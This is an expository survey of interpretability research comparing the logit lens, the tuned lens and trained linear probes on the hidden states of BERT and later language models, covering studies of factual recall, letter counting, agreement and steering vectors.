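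The tuned lens paper draws on earlier probing research. Belrose and colleagues describe classifiers for parts of speech and syntactic structure as a common alternative to their approach, and they call their own lens a probe. They cite Hewitt and Liang to justify their training target, and their search for influential directions builds on amnesic probing.

A later comment on the logit lens post pointed out that Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, they applied BERT's own output layer directly to each of its hidden layers and found that it could reconstruct the input sentence from all of them.

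## Word predictions read from BERT's own layers, 2020–2023

Kao and colleagues brought the readout method to BERT, the model that had made layer-wise probing famous, by applying its output layer to its hidden layers. BERT is harder to read this way than GPT-2, partly because it uses more steps to turn a final hidden state into a word.

### The prediction head

BERT's output step, called its prediction head, has an extra layer before the normalisation and output matrix W that GPT-2 also uses. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) set out in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, it computes

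softmax(W norm(GELU(Mh + c)) + d),

where M is a square matrix and c and d are constants, all learned in training. GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For example, it turns 2 into 1.95 and −2 into −0.05.

Pretraining fitted M, the dense layer in BERT's prediction head, to final hidden states only. If an earlier layer stored a feature with the opposite sign from the final layer, GPT-2's output step would score the wrong words highly, but the feature would still affect the logits. In BERT, GELU could remove most of the feature before it reached the output matrix W.

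The head also favours common words, whatever the hidden state. Kobayashi and colleagues compared BERT-large's average predictions with word frequencies in its training text. When they deleted the constant vector that the head's normalisation adds, the divergence between predictions and frequencies rose from 0.21 to 0.39. In BERT-base, this constant is almost at right angles to the vectors the head adds it to, so the preference for common words comes mainly from the head. A readout can therefore produce plausible common words from a hidden state that contains little information about the sentence.

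### Normalisation after every addition

BERT's layers are also less suited to direct reading than GPT-2's. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write out the computation in each layer, which amounts to

a = norm(h + attention(h)), followed by next h = norm(a + feedforward(a)).

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 leaves its running sum unnormalised until the end. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes that sum as a "highway" that can continue through the whole model, which BERT's design doesn't have.

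Dividing a vector by its standard deviation does little harm to a readout, because it changes all the coordinates in proportion. But each normalisation also multiplies every coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned shift. BERT-large normalises twice per layer, or 24 times between layers 12 and 24. With invented scales of 0.9 for one coordinate and 1 for another at every normalisation, layer 12's contribution to the first coordinate would shrink by 92% relative to its contribution to the second. An output step built for layer 24 would then give the first coordinate far too much influence when applied to layer 12.

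### Reading back the input

Direct reading sometimes works despite these obstacles. Kao and colleagues applied the unchanged head to intermediate layers, using ordinary, unmasked sentences. In most of the models they tried, it returned the input word more than 80% of the time. Given "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", the head recovered every word from layers 8 and 9 of BERT. From layer 0, it recovered *lyrical*, *mix* and *elements* but returned the word piece *-fine* for *of*.

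BERT-large was the exception. Its accuracy was much lower than BERT-base's, especially in the earlier layers. The two models have the same residual connections and kind of normalisation, so, as Kao and colleagues point out, these features alone can't explain why the words are readable in BERT-base.

The high accuracy in BERT-base is hard to reconcile with Voita and colleagues' finding that a masked language model loses information about the current token and recovers it only in layers near the top. The two results are compatible if the head still ranks the word first while the hidden state becomes less distinctive.

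Reading *lyrical* from the hidden state at *lyrical* shows that the word is still recognisable there, but not what BERT would predict from context alone. A masked position always has the same mask token as input, so any guess that varies with the sentence must depend on the context. In Devlin and colleagues' design, most of BERT's word-prediction training also took place at masked positions. The two main studies that followed therefore took their readings there.

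### A new head for each layer

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, asked which layers of BERT-base contain factual knowledge. They considered BERT's original word-prediction head unsuitable for the lower layers, so they trained a new one for each of the 12 layers. Each new head started as a copy of the original, with about 24 million weights. They trained it to fill in masked words in about 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text, while keeping BERT's layers frozen.

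This method is closer to Liu and colleagues' retrained outputs for ELMo than to the logit lens, so, as with any trained probe, some of what a head recovers may come from its own training rather than from the layer it reads.

The questions came from LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues assembled in 2019 from sentences with one token missing. For example, the answer to "The capital of Germany is [MASK]" is *Berlin*. In the table, "any layer" means at least one of the 12 heads ranked the right answer first.

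| Question set | Number of questions | Right at the last layer | Right at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, 41 types of relation | 34,017 | 29% | 34% |
| ConceptNet, general concepts | 12,514 | 15% | 21% |
| Google-RE, births and deaths | 5,528 | 10% | 15% |
| SQuAD, rewritten as gaps | 305 | 13% | 20% |

According to the abstract, intermediate layers contribute 17–60% of the total knowledge found. The rounded scores in the table give smaller shares. Of the questions that some layer answers correctly, the last layer misses 15% on T-REx and about 29% to 35% on the other sets. The abstract's range may instead describe the increase over the last layer's score, which is 17% to 54% in the table. The paper's main text gives an average of about 24%.

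Even 24% may overstate how much BERT loses by its last layer. The combined score counts a question as correct if any of the 12 heads answers it correctly, so it can't be lower than the last layer's score. If researchers trained 12 heads on the last layer alone, from different random starts, those heads would probably also differ on some questions and score higher together than separately. Comparing the two combined scores would show how much of the increase comes from using different layers.

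Some answers seem to fade in later layers. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", layer 10 gave *Philadelphia*, which ranked only 26th at the last layer. But average scores rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. Only 7% of the T-REx relation types, or about three of the 41, scored better on average at an intermediate layer than at the last, including membership of an organisation. The official language of a place was identifiable only in the last two layers.

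In an extended version of the paper, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) compared the steep rise after layer 8 with Tenney and colleagues' centre of gravity for coreference, near layer 16 of 24. Both are about two thirds of the way up the network. Wallat and colleagues suggest that BERT has to match different mentions of an entity before it can attribute facts to that entity. But the sample questions mention each entity only once, so answering them shouldn't require any matching within the sentence.

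Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the rise also has a simpler explanation, since the test consists of filling gaps and BERT's last layers specialise in that task. They also cite earlier work in which BERT tended to guess French citizenship for people with French-sounding names, so a right answer need not be a remembered fact.

The top layers depend heavily on the training objective. After Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to find answers in SQuAD passages, its last-layer score on T-REx fell from 29% to 6%, while its any-layer score fell from 34% to 15%. Up to layer 6, the fine-tuned models they compared scored nearly the same as the original.

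### Mapping each layer to the last

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) kept BERT's own head and trained only a linear map in front of it. For each layer ℓ, they found the matrix A(ℓ) that minimises

Σ ‖A(ℓ)h(ℓ) − h(last)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the mapped state and the true final state, summed over the training examples. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed at about the same time, learns to match the final prediction instead and includes a constant.

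The training examples were 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with one randomly chosen token masked. Only the hidden states at the masked position were used. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so each map has about a million weights, which ordinary linear regression can fit quickly.

Yom Din and colleagues then compared two readings on 3,000 other sentences. The mapped reading passes the state through A(ℓ) and then the head, while the direct reading uses only the head. For each reading, the researchers measured precision at k, the share of sentences in which its top-ranked word is among the k most probable words in BERT's final prediction.

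In the first ten layers, direct reading scored close to zero whether k was 1, 5 or 10. Mapped readings scored between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and k. From layer 3 onwards, the mapped reading's top prediction matched BERT's final one more than a quarter of the time. Maps fitted to news sentences worked almost as well on Wikipedia, and maps fitted to Wikipedia worked almost as well on news.

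Yom Din and colleagues conclude that BERT often predicts its final output in early layers. However, some of the agreement between early and final predictions could come from the regression that maps early states to final ones. When the regression has little information about a sentence, its best estimate is close to the average final state, which the prediction head tends to turn into a common word. That reading would count as correct whenever BERT's own prediction was the same word. The regression can also infer an answer that BERT computes only in later layers, as the tuned lens can.

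Their early-stopping experiment supports a more modest conclusion. BERT stopped at the first layer where its top prediction was far enough ahead of the second. To match the final top prediction 95% of the time, it still needed an average of about 19 of its 24 layers with the maps, and between 20 and 21 with direct reading.

Direct reading also failed to estimate the final hidden state, and Yom Din and colleagues infer from this that every layer changes the states substantially. Kao and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that each layer changes the input only a little. The results probably differ partly because the two groups studied different positions. At an ordinary position, the input already contains the word and BERT can keep it, while at a masked position BERT has to build a prediction from a generic starting vector. Model size may matter too, since Kao and colleagues' direct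 readings were also much worse for BERT-large.

### One gap at three depths

In one of Yom Din and colleagues' test sentences, BERT must fill the gap after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in". BERT's top five guesses at three layers were as follows.

| Layer | Direct reading | Mapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement, -ostal, -com | time, it, her, them, work |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors, cycling, pennsylvania | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 |
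| 24 | september, november, december, august, july | the same |

The direct readings at layers 4 and 12 have little to do with the sentence. *Fellowship* and *-com* are also among the top five at layer 4 for an unrelated sentence about continuing to read, and *seniors* appears for both sentences at layer 12. These words probably come from something that all masked states at a layer share. Belrose and colleagues found a similar bias in direct readings of other models.

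The mapped predictions at layer 4 can all follow *in*, but most make little sense after *surgery*. By layer 12 they are all years, and at layer 24 they are all months. Layer 12 would fail under precision at 5 because *2009* is not among the final layer's top five, even though BERT seems to have enough information by then to identify the missing word as a date.

The change from years to months is harder to interpret. If the layer 12 state encoded only that a date was expected, the regression would map it to the dates that usually fill such gaps in Wikipedia, which may well be years. The readout could therefore show a year even if the state contained nothing specific to years.

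Yom Din and colleagues also checked guesses by hand for 50 news sentences, at every layer from 0 to 24. Of the mapped guesses, 85.4% fitted the context, compared with 52.8% of the direct ones. They counted a guess as fitting if it was grammatically plausible, a test that words like *it* pass easily. The mapped and direct guesses are identical at layer 24, so these averages understate the difference at lower layers.

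### The same layers in linguistic probes

Liu and colleagues published linear-probe scores for every layer of BERT-large, so their results cover the same three depths. The last two rows of the table repeat the top guesses for the surgery sentence.

| BERT-large | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.6 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Supertags | 88.5 | 92.8 | 87.7 |
| Named entities | 71.1 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
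| Conjuncts | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.4 |
| Direct reading | fellowship | cyclist | september |
| Mapped reading | time | 2009 | september |

Predictions read directly from layer 4 almost never match BERT's own prediction, but the part-of-speech probe at that layer is right for more than 95% of words. By layer 4, the probe has made 84% of its total improvement from layer 0 to its best layer, compared with 75% for supertags, 56% for named entities and 21% for conjuncts. Meaningless readouts from BERT's lower layers are therefore not evidence that those layers lack grammatical information.

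In BERT's top layers, the readouts improve while the probe scores fall. Between layers 20 and 24, the part-of-speech score drops from 96.1 to 92.6 and the named-entity score from about 84 to 75. Over the same layers, the readouts necessarily converge on BERT's final prediction. This pattern fits the trade-off Liu and colleagues proposed between word prediction and linguistic information.

The comparison is loose because the probes and the maps used different hidden states. The probes labelled words that BERT could see, and about 90% of part-of-speech tags can be predicted from the word alone. At a masked position, BERT has to infer the part of speech from context, so a probe there would start from a much lower score and might peak at another layer. Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT-base give a reason to expect a different peak, since removing part-of-speech information did the most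 damage at different layers for masked and unmasked text.

Probes are scored against human annotations, while a readout counts as correct when it matches BERT's final prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. Readout precision therefore reaches 100% at layer 24 by definition.

Liu and colleagues' part-of-speech probe learned 1,024 weights per label from human annotation, while each of Yom Din and colleagues' maps learned about a million weights from BERT's final states. When a layer gives a poor direct reading but a good probe score, the difference may therefore show only that the probe was trained on that layer and the head was not. Liu and colleagues also used a version of BERT-large that distinguishes capital letters, which help to identify names, while Yom Din and colleagues used a version that doesn't.

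## Probes and vocabulary readouts compared on the same hidden states

The probes and readouts of BERT-large used different sentences and positions, which limits any comparison between them. Applying both methods to the same hidden state has four possible outcomes.

| Probe | Readout | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| finds the property | shows it | A classifier can recover the property, and the output step already turns it into suitable words. |
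| finds it | does not show it | A classifier can recover the property, but the property has little visible effect on the top-ranked words. |
| does not find it | shows it | The probe was too simple or had too few examples. |
| does not find it | does not show it | Very little. The property may be absent, or it may be present in a form that neither method detects. |

When the probe and the readout disagree in the experiments below, usually the probe succeeds and the readout fails. When only the readout succeeds, the result is more informative about the probe than about the model, because a readout is itself a kind of probe.

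### A readout as a probe with fixed weights

Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word should be *are*, not *is*. The logit lens ranks *are* above *is* when

(w(are) − w(is)) · norm(h) > 0,

where w(are) and w(is) are the two words' rows in the output matrix. This is a linear probe for grammatical number, with weights that come from the model instead of from labelled examples. A researcher who trains a probe on the same normalised states can choose any weights, including these. The best possible linear probe is therefore at least as accurate as this readout.

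The same reasoning covers more complicated uses of a readout. To estimate how likely the next word is to be an adjective, for example, a researcher might add up the probabilities of all the adjectives. That sum is calculated from the hidden state alone, so a flexible enough probe could learn to calculate it. A linear probe might fail because softmax is not linear, and any probe can fail if it has too little training data.

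A probe can detect a property that a vocabulary readout doesn't show, because a readout ranks single words, while a probe can use any direction in the hidden state, including directions that hardly affect which word ranks first. Grammatical number is unusually well suited to a readout because English has pairs of words, such as *is* and *are*, that differ in little else. Most edge-probing labels have no such pair.

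### What the full set of logits keeps

The readout's disadvantage comes almost entirely from looking at only a few words. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the output matrix has three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (3, 5) gives logits of 3, 5 and 8. Anyone with the matrix and all three logits can recover the state, because the first two logits are its coordinates. But someone who sees only the top word can infer only that both coordinates are positive, because every such state ranks the third word first.

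Real models have far more logits than they need for this. The largest GPT-2 turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits. If no column of W is a combination of the others, the calculation can be reversed exactly:

norm(h) = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz.

Normalisation has already removed the mean and overall scale of h, and softmax can remove one more direction, the one that would raise all the logits equally. Everything else survives. It follows that a linear probe on the normalised state has an exact equivalent that uses the logits, although the equivalent may combine thousands of them. (In BERT, the argument applies to the vector that reaches the output matrix. The dense layer and GELU before it can lose information.)

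How easily the state can be recovered in practice depends on the matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the singular values of output matrices, which measure how strongly changes along each of a set of independent directions affect the logits. If a direction has a singular value of 0.01, a change of size 1 in the hidden state along that direction changes the logits by a total size of 0.01 spread over the whole vocabulary, which rounding could hide.

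### From a hidden layer to the answer "yes"

The image experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues show how many logits a probe needs in practice. The main experiment used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and the model had to say in one word whether a particular object was present. The linear probes received the hidden states or the logits from which the model produced that word.

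The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions where the object was present. L is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 for the three models in the study. There are eight possible colours and two sizes.

| What the probe receives | Object's colour, accuracy | Object's size, accuracy | Number of other objects, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
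| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 final logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final logits for all variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10 to 13) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Top L final logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Top 2L final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Top 15L final logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A probe can recover almost nothing about colour from the top two logits, but it recovers as much from a few dozen as from the best hidden layer. Size and the number of other objects require more logits, and both scores keep improving as the researchers add them, as the argument about full logits predicts. The top 2L final logits give the probe as many numbers as the tuned-lens scores do, but work much better for colour and slightly worse for counting the other objects.

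The colour result needs some caution because the question often names the colour, as in "gray rubber cube". A probe could then succeed by recovering that word, without any information from the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated properties mentioned in the question from unmentioned ones. Accuracy was higher for the mentioned properties, but the probes also recovered the unmentioned ones well above chance.

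Restricting the logits also changes the layer at which a property seems most accessible. Probes on hidden states did best at an intermediate layer, but probes on one layer's tuned-lens logits did best at the final layer. A researcher using only the logits would conclude that information about the object peaks at the final layer, although it is at least as accessible in earlier hidden states.

### Different depths for the same answer

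In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that when Gemma-2 models were given analogies, the logit lens gave the right symbol a high probability only in the later layers. In one of their prompts, symbol 1 has relation *a* to symbol 2 and relation *b* to symbol 3, while symbol 6 has relation *a* to symbol 4 and relation *b* to symbol 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, then 3 corresponds to 7.

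The lens can underestimate what earlier layers contain, so the researchers also trained a linear probe on each layer of Gemma-2-9B to pick the correct option in analogy questions. The probability of the right answer typically rose at earlier layers with the probe than with the lens. Both probabilities rose as the hidden states of corresponding items moved closer together, which the researchers measured separately from either method.

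The probe's lead has two possible explanations. The model may have computed the answer early and stored it in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode. Or the earlier layers may have contained only the relations between the items, from which the probe learned to compute the answer. The comparison had no control task, and even a control task would not fully separate these explanations. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about mechanisms is correlational.

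The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the main limitation of vocabulary readouts as the assumption that intermediate states share a space with the output vocabulary. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption holds for only some layers of Huginn-3.5B. This model runs the same four layers repeatedly, then passes the result through two final layers, called the coda, before its output step. The researchers compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes a hidden state through the coda before decoding it.

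On arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, the logit lens and the coda lens gave nearly opposite results from the same hidden states. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words like *answer* and *clarification*. After the fourth, the logit lens returned words like *unity* and *friendships*, while the coda lens returned digits. Using only one of these lenses would have led to the wrong conclusion about which layers carry numerical information.

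Even at the fourth layer, the coda lens isn't clearly the better of the two. The coda's two layers process the state further and can bring in information from other positions, so some of the digits may come from the coda and not from the state under study. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's states look different because they have to work as input to both the next repetition and the coda.

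### Counts that the models don't report

Counting letters is a useful test because the right answer is a single token and models often get it wrong. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models were about as accurate as random guessing among the three.

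Linear probes did much better. They recovered the number of times a letter occurred from the hidden state at the word's last token, with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even though the training and test sets shared no words. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on individual tokens was above 90% in the early layers, but it stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number.

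These scores may reflect stored spelling rather than a count made in response to the question. The number of *p*'s in *apple* is part of its spelling, which a token's hidden state might contain whatever the prompt asked. Probing for letters that the prompt didn't mention would help to distinguish the two.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one, and found that it widened in the last layers. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly everything, and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. In Llama 3.2 3B, which spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers, the corresponding increase was 7%. The researchers conclude that a few components near the top of the network suppress the correct answer.

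The lens results alone are weak evidence for suppression. They come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead of the right one by the final layer. The gap between them would also widen if the earlier readouts spread their probability over many unrelated tokens and the right answer had never led.

Activation patching gives some independent support. The researchers altered a prompt so that its answer changed, then copied in activations from the original prompt, which should make the original answer more likely. Copying in the activations of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made that answer less likely, as would be expected if the head suppresses the correct count.

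Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, compared a linear probe with the logit lens on questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Both methods used Qwen3-8B's hidden states, averaged over the places where the passage mentioned a cat. The probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would mean no error. The logit lens identified the right number at most 23.4% of the time.

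Much of this contrast comes from the choice of position. At the word *cat*, the model is predicting what follows *cat*, so there is no reason to expect its output step to favour the total. The probe's R² was also 0.977 at the lowest layer tested, which suggests that it could estimate the count from fairly simple cues.

Garcia attributes the models' errors to geometry. The directions that encode the count are almost at right angles to the output matrix's rows for digits, with cosines no larger than 0.032 in absolute value (0 is an exact right angle). Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so, as Garcia notes, the measured values are no different from chance. They show that the count direction has no special connection to the digits, not that training pushed the two apart.

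Garcia tested two repairs that help locate the problem. The first retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the evaluation allowed only those digits as answers, but it was 0% in ordinary text generation. The second instead trained small additions to the attention weights, which raised accuracy in ordinary generation from 7.2% to 83.1%, averaged over training runs that mixed several counting and arithmetic tasks. The right digit's median rank at the last layer improved from about 55,000 to 1.

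The second repair suggests that the main problem arose before the output step, in getting the count to the position where it was needed. This fits the lower probe accuracy that Datta and colleagues found at the end of their prompts. Garcia acknowledges this earlier failure but emphasises the mismatch with the digit rows in the paper's title and summary.

### Subject–verb agreement

Few studies directly compare probes and vocabulary readouts on grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It uses BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, to compare a probe on a model's best layer with the probability that the model's final output gives to each sentence. For subject–verb agreement, the probe's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and the probability-based scores from 0.60 to 0.88. The probe scored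 higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other.

Here too, the hidden states contain information that the output doesn't show directly. A sentence's probability depends on how common and predictable its words are as well as on its grammar, and a probe can learn to ignore those other influences. The comparison doesn't show at which layer a readout would begin to favour the correct verb.

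Probes and readouts don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) makes this point about most earlier studies of grammatical number, which relied on probes alone. Amnesic probing was one response to this limitation. Agreement allows a more specific test because the researcher can predict which wrong word should appear.

Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran such a test on BERT. The method first finds a small set of directions that separate singular from plural, then reflects a hidden state to the other side. For a single direction w of length 1, the reflection is

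h′ = h − 2(w·h)w.

The intervention changes a component of 3 along w to −3, whereas amnesic probing would change it to 0. If BERT uses this direction, it should now produce plural verbs for singular subjects and vice versa. The intervention changed BERT's accuracy as predicted, which connects a direction a probe can find with a change in the words a readout would show.

Hao also found that information about number starts at the subject's position in the lowest layer and reaches the verb's position by the final layer. A probe at the subject could therefore detect number in the lowest layer while a readout at the verb detects it only in the final layer, and both results would be correct for the positions they measure.

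*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) also studied agreement, with a less definite result. Number seemed to become easier to decode after layer 7, but disabling the parts of the network that the method had identified caused only small drops in agreement, at layers 7 and 18. The paper suggests that several parts may compute number redundantly, in which case removing any one of them would have little effect even if the model depends on number.

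### Steering when neither method finds the answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared the logit lens with function-vector interventions on twelve tasks, including forming past tenses and plurals. To make a function vector, Nadaf averaged the hidden states from prompts with worked examples of a task, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the hidden state of a new prompt should make the model perform the task.

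Function vectors worked particularly well on grammatical tasks, with accuracy of 82% to 98% on past tenses and 85% to 100% on plurals, depending on the model. When Nadaf decoded the vectors with the output matrix, the top words were incoherent, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy. The vectors seem to work more like instructions for a task than answers to it.

Nadaf compared the lens with steering on six models and twelve tasks, for 72 combinations. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer, and steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. Steering succeeded and the lens failed in ten combinations, while the reverse happened in three.

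Nadaf then trained a small non-linear probe on the ten cases that the lens had missed. The probe recovered the answer in five of them, and none of Nadaf's methods recovered it in the other five. On a task about the colours of objects, probes scored above 0.82 but failed a control test, because they relied on how often each colour occurred in the answers. A high probe score alongside a poor readout can therefore mean that the probe is wrong.

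Every decoder failed in five cases, but the decoders examined hidden states without the function vector, so the answer may not have existed yet. The failures therefore don't show that the answer was hidden especially well. Function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable in layers 28 to 32. That leaves more than 20 layers in which the model could compute the answer after the vector specifies the task.

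These results also count against using the difference between the two methods to predict whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a logit lens with a trained non-linear correction before the output matrix, minus the accuracy of the plain logit lens. It treats a large gap as a sign that the information is in a non-linear form and that steering is unlikely to work. But steering worked in the five cases where Nadaf's probe succeeded and the lens failed. A non-linear correction can also learn a linear one, such as exchanging two coordinates, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that the encoding is non-linear. Comparing the non-linear correction with a full tuned lens would help to distinguish linear from non-linear encodings. Nadaf's tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate, which may be why it closed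 just one of 14 gaps.

### A readable state that the model can't use

Even a very accurate readout can mislead readers about what later layers can do. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small transformers that apply the same three layers repeatedly. One task was to follow a chain of relations from a starting entity, such as finding Ann's mother, then her mother's employer, then the employer's home city. In one of the two designs, the intermediate entities appeared at successive positions as the model repeated its layers.

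Liang and colleagues took the hidden state for an intermediate entity soon after the model had computed it, and again after several more repetitions. The logit lens still identified the entity from the second state 96.9% of the time. But when they inserted each state at a later point in the chain, the model's score for the next entity was 0.650 with the first state and 0.038 with the second.

The two kinds of state differed along a shared direction. Adding this direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from the fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. The entity's identity was readable throughout, but the model could continue the chain only if the state also had the right component along this direction. These were small models trained on artificial tasks, so it is unclear how common states with readable but unusable information are in ordinary language models.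 The results do show that agreement between a probe and a readout would not be enough to establish that a model uses the information.

### Why linear readouts work at all

Transformers contain many non-linear steps, so it isn't obvious why multiplying a hidden state by a matrix should reveal so much. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture requires this, because any feature that has to pass through a linear step must take a form that step can transmit. The output matrix is linear, and so is the part of attention that copies information between positions, though not the part that chooses which positions to attend to.

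Their theorem concerns features that have the same meaning in many contexts, such as whether the next verb should be plural. It assumes that some fixed weighted sum of the logits depends only on the feature's value:

φ · Wh(c) = g(f(c)).

Here h(c) is the hidden state in context c, f(c) is the value of the feature, φ contains the weights and g turns each value into a number. The left side equals w · h(c), where w = Wᵀφ. The hidden states of two contexts with the same feature value must therefore have the same component along w, and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. If w is (0, 1), for instance, two plural contexts could have the states (2, 3) and (7, 3), but not (2, 3) and (7, −3). A linear probe with the weights w would work in every context.

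The proof is short because the theorem already assumes that a linear step can decode the feature. It concludes that such a feature has a linear form, but it doesn't show that parts of speech or coreference must be features of this kind. Feed-forward steps are non-linear, so a feature that only they use could take another form. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for features that affect only where attention is directed.

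In an experiment that supports this argument, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap back to 0 after 96. They replaced the usual linear output with one that had a hidden layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs with different random starts, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too, so a non-linear output allows a linear representation but does not require one.

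The theorem assumes a left-to-right model with a linear output, but BERT's prediction head has a non-linear step before the output matrix, so the theorem can't fully explain why linear probes work so well on BERT. BERT's attention copies information linearly, which may be part of the reason. Saurez and colleagues also mention a competing explanation by Jiang and colleagues, who attribute linear structure to next-word prediction and the way gradient descent adjusts the weights.

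The theory leads to a method that falls between a probe and a readout. If the hidden state for *France* points in the direction that represents France, it should also identify "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without labelled examples. Saurez and colleagues tested this by comparing descriptions with the names of the possible answers. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head matched 84% of animal descriptions to the correct one of six classes, and 83% of country descriptions to the correct one of five. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from only the best of many heads.

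None of the eight tasks involved parts of speech or sentence structure. A direct test would be to check whether the hidden state for the word *adjective* points towards the states of actual adjectives. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 give some reason to doubt that it does, since the model could predict that an adjective should come next without *adjective* appearing anywhere in the readout.
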